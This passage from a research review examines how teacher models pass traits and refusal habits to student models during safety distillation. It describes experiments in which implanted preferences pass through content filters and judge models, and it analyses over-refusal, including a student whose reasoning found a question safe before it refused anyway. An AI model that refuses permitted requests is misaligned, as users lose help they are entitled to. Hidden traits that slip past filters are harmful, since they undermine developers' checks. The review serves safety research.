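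Every row shows more successes than chance would produce, so traits do transfer between different models, but much more weakly than within the same model. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to reduce the student's general language ability. The Pythia models were small and had no chat training. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, even when it was both teacher and student.

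The results were less reassuring when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as small models often do. In Tang and colleagues' version, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the probabilities included those for animal names, so the trait was not really hidden. When the team left these names out in one pairing of two Pythia models of different sizes, the transfer almost disappeared.

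Ordinary prose can also pass a trait between model families. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. A rule-based filter and a judge model that knew the target removed every answer in which they detected the preference. Students from other families still acquired the preference. Later work found subtle traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and judge models could often identify. These traces probably explain why the preference passed between families when traits in number lists mostly did not. Safety answers are much more like this prose than like lists of numbers.

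### Where safety data is exposed

Filtering by content can't rule out subliminal learning when the teacher and student share a base model, because the number lists had passed such a filter and still transmitted the trait. This risk applies to a laboratory that trains a new model on text from a closely related one. A student trained on its own ordinary answers is at less risk, because the teacher is the same model and has no additional trait to pass on ($\Delta_T$ is zero in the theorem).

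The risk arises when developers alter the teacher model before it generates data. Teams that need harmful material often use a model without safety training, or instruct a model to play an attacker. If they then train another copy of the same base model on that text, they reproduce the set-up of the owl experiment with a more worrying trait. *Constitutional AI* came close to this, because a model trained only to be helpful wrote the revised answers used to train its successor. None of the subliminal learning experiments described here tested such a pipeline, and the successor's explicit harmlessness training could easily outweigh a faint signal in the other direction.

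When the teacher is a stronger model from another family, such as GPT-4o writing for a Llama student, a change in the student is more likely to come from the visible content and style of the answers than from hidden transfer. For example, the students that became less safe after copying o1-mini had trained on many answers that openly discussed dangerous subjects.

The size of the effect in practice is also uncertain because the researchers implanted the traits on purpose and made them strong. One of the instructions told the teacher that it loved cats and thought about them "all the time". An ordinary teacher's biases are weaker, and it has many at once. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex ones need further study. The researchers also knew which trait to test for, whereas a developer checking a new student would have to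 guess.

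## Tests of ways to reduce the teacher's influence

A developer can have the student write its own training answers, use the teacher only to score what the student writes, or find the examples that did harm and retrain without them. Researchers have tested all three on small open models. Some checks that need less compute can catch source cues before training starts.

### Letting the student write the answers

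In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers at Multiverse Computing trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. Their method, boundary-aware self-distillation, takes most of its training answers from the student model itself. To get a refusal, the team took a harmful prompt, added an instruction to refuse, and sampled the student's reply. They kept the reply if a guard model, WildGuard, classified it as a refusal.

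With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of about 40,000 prompts (19.9%) produced no accepted refusal. Discarding them would probably remove the prompts the student most needs to learn from, so self-generated data can have the same acceptance bias as teacher-generated data. Retrying in up to four stages, with stronger instructions in the later ones, left 79 failures.

Training on these refusals alone made the student refuse far too much. It refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Its refusal rate on harmful political prompts also rose, from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe replies on three general sets of harmful prompts fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Changing who writes the refusals doesn't prevent over-refusal if the training data contains only refusals.

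The team therefore added harmless examples, including a set called FakeHarm. It covers 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent verbs aimed at objects, historical questions and satire. Seven types use a grid that pairs risky terms with safe contexts, for example "shoot" in competitive games or "morphine" in academic chemistry. The other eleven use a single topic that is harmless in itself. A generator wrote five short prompts for each cell, and the team removed near-duplicates.

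The team next removed 157 of the 12,175 prompts because WildGuard classified them as harmful, and then another 63 because the student hadn't given a verified compliant answer. Homonyms and figures of speech make up 49% of the remaining 11,955 prompts, while half of the types have fewer than 100 prompts each.

FakeHarm reduced over-refusal compared with training on refusals alone, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect on harmful compliance. According to the main text, unsafe replies fell, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because refusal-only training had left almost no unsafe replies to remove. During training, the unsafe rate varied by about 10 percentage points in runs that included FakeHarm or the student's own answers to other harmless prompts, compared with about half a point in refusal-only runs.

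Another comparison tested whether it matters who writes the harmless answers. The team took about 5,000 prompts from SafeChain, a safety dataset, and trained the student on either SafeChain's answers, which came from a stronger model, or its own verified answers. With the student's own answers, over-refusal on XSTest was 5.2% instead of 15.2% in one version of the training and 4.4% instead of 25.2% in another, but unsafe replies increased modestly. The 10-point difference is less certain than the larger one, because repeating other training runs with a different random seed changed the XSTest rate by up to eight points. Nobody had verified SafeChain's answers, so verification may also explain some of the difference in both versions.

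In both cases, training penalised the student at each token for moving away from the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The harmless answers only supplied the text on which the two were compared. The result suggests that this penalty works better on text the student would write itself, but it doesn't show what would happen if the student were trained to imitate the external answers.

The team also built pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, on the same political topic. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to refusal training cut wrongful refusals on held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also cut correct refusals of the harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. A second student model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed the same pattern in a similar test but still wrongly refused 28.7% of the harmless prompts.

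The held-out pairs came from the same pair generator, so they may share its artefacts. In both published examples, the harmless prompt is a question beginning with "What", while the harmful one is a command beginning with "Advocate" or "Write". A student could separate these by grammar alone. Two examples are too few to show how common the pattern is. A test with factual commands and manipulative questions would show whether the student relies on it.

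A more basic limit is that self-generated data can't teach what the student never produces. If a student gives an acceptable answer in 1% of attempts, four attempts will yield one only about 4% of the time. For failed prompts, the team attached a general refusal that the student had written for another prompt. That works for refusals, which can be generic, but not for careful answers to borderline questions, because those answers depend on the prompt.

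The data also preserves the student's existing bias. FakeHarm's second filter discards the harmless prompts that the student refuses, although these are the ones it should learn to answer. The filter removed only 0.5% of the prompts for Qwen3-8B, but it would remove more for a student that refuses more often. Schaffelder and Gatt found with their smaller student that self-generated answers to general questions don't guarantee safety.

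### Letting the teacher score the student's text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never trains on text the teacher wrote, but the teacher still influences what the student learns to write.

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding a steering vector for refusal, calculated from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, to a chat model's activations. The steered model refused almost everything, so it would be useless for writing data. When asked who Larry Page is, one such teacher replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal activities.

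The student was the same chat model without the vector. It wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training compared its probabilities with the teacher's for only 50 "safety tokens", such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". At each position, the loss was

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of safety tokens, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities.

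The table shows the average attack success rate on seven tests before and after training, and the share of 805 harmless instructions that each model refused.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Harmless refusals, original model | Harmless refusals, steered teacher | Harmless refusals, trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% to 0.9% | 2.2% | 98.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% to 1.5% | 1.4% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
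| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% to 4.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% to 3.5% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.2% |

The students didn't learn to refuse everything as the teacher did, although the safety gains were small for the Llama models. But most of the harmless instructions were easy to recognise as harmless, such as questions about how to clean a showerhead, so the results don't show how the students would treat a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

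It's also unclear what protected the students from over-refusal. They trained on few prompts, all of them harmful, and the loss covered few tokens. Li and colleagues trained another version on the whole vocabulary, but compared it with SafeSteer on maths and coding, not on refusals. SafeSteer kept more of its maths and coding skills. Its average scores for general ability fell by less than one point when the models always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

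The choice of tokens was critical. To choose them, the team had the steered teacher refuse harmless instructions, then counted which tokens the steering had made much more probable. When they used the unsteered Llama-3-8B's answers instead, most of the selected tokens were paragraph breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the attack success rate on one test rose from 1% to 75%. Token selection can therefore introduce artefacts even when scores replace teacher-written data.

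The training objective can also cause over-refusal that the teacher doesn't have. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compared two forms of on-policy distillation. The sequence-level form compares the probabilities of whole answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}\right]$$

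Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer sampled from the student, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The token-level form adds up separate comparisons at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_l D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<l})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<l}$ is the answer before token $l$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two next-token distributions are. Token-level training treats the sampled answer as fixed, so the student can't reduce the loss by choosing an opening that makes later agreement easier. Under the sequence-level loss, it can.

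Strauss and colleagues proved that a sequence-level update is the same as a token-level update towards an altered teacher:

$$\bar\pi_T(v \mid x, c) \propto \pi_T(v \mid x, c)\,e^{-R(v)}$$

In this formula, $c$ is the text so far and $v$ is a possible next token. $R(v)$ measures how much the student and teacher differ over everything that could follow $v$. The altered teacher favours tokens after which the two models already agree, even if the real teacher gives those tokens low probability. The researchers call this future agreement bias.

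Refusals are short and formulaic, so two models' predictions soon converge once a refusal has begun, while a helpful answer has hundreds of tokens on which they can differ. Suppose the teacher answers a harmless request 90% of the time and refuses it the other 10%, and that $R$ is 11 after a helpful opening and 1 after a refusal. That gap of 10 is only 0.05 per token over a 200-token answer, but it multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the altered teacher refuses 99.96% of the time.

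The bias weakens as the student learns to match the teacher's later tokens, but recovery can be very slow. In a toy task, a student has to take the correct turn at every fork of a tree. The teacher nearly always turns correctly, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random, as the untrained student does, so from there both have the same probability of taking each turn. In a deep enough tree, one sequence-level update makes the student take the wrong first turn almost every time, and the number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially with the square of the tree's depth.

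Strauss and colleagues tested the prediction on refusals by training a Qwen3-1.7B student with a Qwen3-8B teacher on about 6,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign prompts, but after sequence-level training the student refused nearly all of them. Three token-level versions of the training brought the student's refusal rates closer to the teacher's, lowering them on benign prompts and raising them on harmful ones.

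The result also held for a pair of Gemma 3 models and for Qwen models that reasoned before replying. In one case, the student concluded in its reasoning that a question about exterminating computer viruses was safe, but it replied "I refuse to answer." The prompts told the models to refuse requests they considered unsafe, which may have made refusals more uniform than usual and strengthened the effect.

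SafeSteer uses a token-level loss, so it avoids this bias. But token-level training teaches the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. A student that matched the Qwen teacher perfectly would also refuse 17.5% of the benign prompts.

The choice of $D$ affects whether the student can learn something it rarely writes. Two common choices are forward and reverse KL divergence, which average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities using the teacher's and the student's probabilities respectively. Leaving out a factor that both share, a training step changes the student's score for token $v$ in proportion to

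$$\text{forward: } \pi_T(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$$

$$\text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(v)\left[\ln\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)\right]$$

The reverse update is multiplied by the student's probability for the token. If there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.1%, the forward update is about 100 times larger.

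Strauss and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on code that required functions released after the student model. On prompts where the student initially gave the correct function's opening token a probability of 0.1% or less, forward KL quickly brought the student up to the teacher's success rate, while reverse KL was much slower. On maths problems the student could already partly solve, reverse KL did as well or better. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the smallest student scored 51.5% with reverse KL and 47.5% with forward KL.

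SafeSteer uses reverse KL, which suits a chat model that can already refuse. Forward KL would probably work better for a student that never gives careful answers to borderline questions. Forward KL can raise the probability of a token the student has never sampled, which training on the student's own filtered answers can't do.

### Finding the pairs that did harm

Removing bad examples requires knowing which ones caused the problem. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with released versions from before and after preference training. When some harmful requests included a formatting instruction, the earlier version refused them but the later one answered. One such request asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words". Both versions refused it without the word limit.

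The researchers calculated a behaviour vector $b$ from 150 such prompts. For each prompt, they fed both versions' replies to the earlier model, and subtracted its average activity on the refusal from its average activity on the harmful reply. They did the same for every pair in the preference data, subtracting the rejected answer's activity from the chosen answer's to get a vector $d_i$. They then ranked the pairs by

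$$\cos(b, d_i) = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

A high value means that the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change.

The highest-ranked pairs had harmful or explicit prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The top five included crude comedy about a real American football player and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

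The researchers repeated the preference training with different changes to the data and tested each new model on 120 prompts from real users' conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful replies | Reported effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in maths, instruction following or over-refusal |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% | Small loss in maths |
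| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No loss in maths |

Relabelling worked better than removal, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong for a model meant to refuse these requests. Some other labels wrongly favoured refusals. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Removing only the highest-ranked pairs leaves examples like this in the data, which could teach the model to over-refuse.

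The four models made up a fifth of the sources but accounted for most of the problem, which is direct evidence that the choice of teacher matters. The likely cause was the kind of content they would produce, rather than a hidden cue in their style.

Ranking the whole dataset with the behaviour vector cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for using a language model as a judge and $320 for a method based on training gradients. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, both alternatives reduced harmful replies less than the vector did, although they did better than it when the number removed was smallest. The $30 excludes retraining and the cost of building the vector, for which the researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 8,000 candidate prompts, with and without formatting instructions, from both versions of the model.

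The method works only for a fault that the developer has already noticed. Goodfire also tried grouping ordinary test prompts with the training pairs that affected the model in similar ways. The grouping revealed a general increase in harmful compliance, but Goodfire doesn't claim that it alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

### Checks before training

The quickest check for source cues is to count how many examples of each label came from each model, prompt template and source dataset.

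A developer can train a small classifier on features that shouldn't reveal the label, such as length, punctuation or the first three words. On 1,000 unseen examples split evenly between two labels, guessing scores 50% on average with a standard error of 1.6 points, so a score of 55% indicates that these features do reveal the label. A classifier that reads the full text is less informative, because it can also use the difference the student is supposed to learn.

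Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier that couldn't see the captions to show that this kind of check can find artefacts. It's less certain that removing a cue will help. In *More is Less*, removing three suspected cues one at a time didn't make the student model safer.

If the same teacher writes both classes, most differences in authorship should disappear, judging by Sun and colleagues' results. The SafeChain comparison partly tests this remedy, because the student had already written the refusals. When it also wrote the harmless answers, over-refusal fell, though verification may have contributed. The developer still has to check that the instructions for the two classes don't add another cue, and that the teacher will write both.

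A human-written test set measures the damage from the teacher's influence but doesn't prevent it. The most useful figure is the gap between the student's scores on human-written and teacher-written prompts, because a large gap suggests that the student has learned the teacher's habits. The set needn't be large. With 250 harmless prompts, the number of safe prompts in XSTest, a measured over-refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Fence and HarmAug experiments both included tests on human-written text.

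Swapping the teacher costs more, but a small sample is enough for a first look. The developer gives the same instructions to a second model, which should come from a different model family so that the two teachers share fewer patterns. The second model writes perhaps 1,000 examples, people check the labels, and the developer tests the student on them. If accuracy falls from 95% on the first teacher's examples to 70% on the second's, the student has probably learned something specific to the first teacher, unless the second teacher's examples are harder. In related tests, Goodfire removed four models and *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* compared sources. Both changed the source of the training answers and found large effects on safety.
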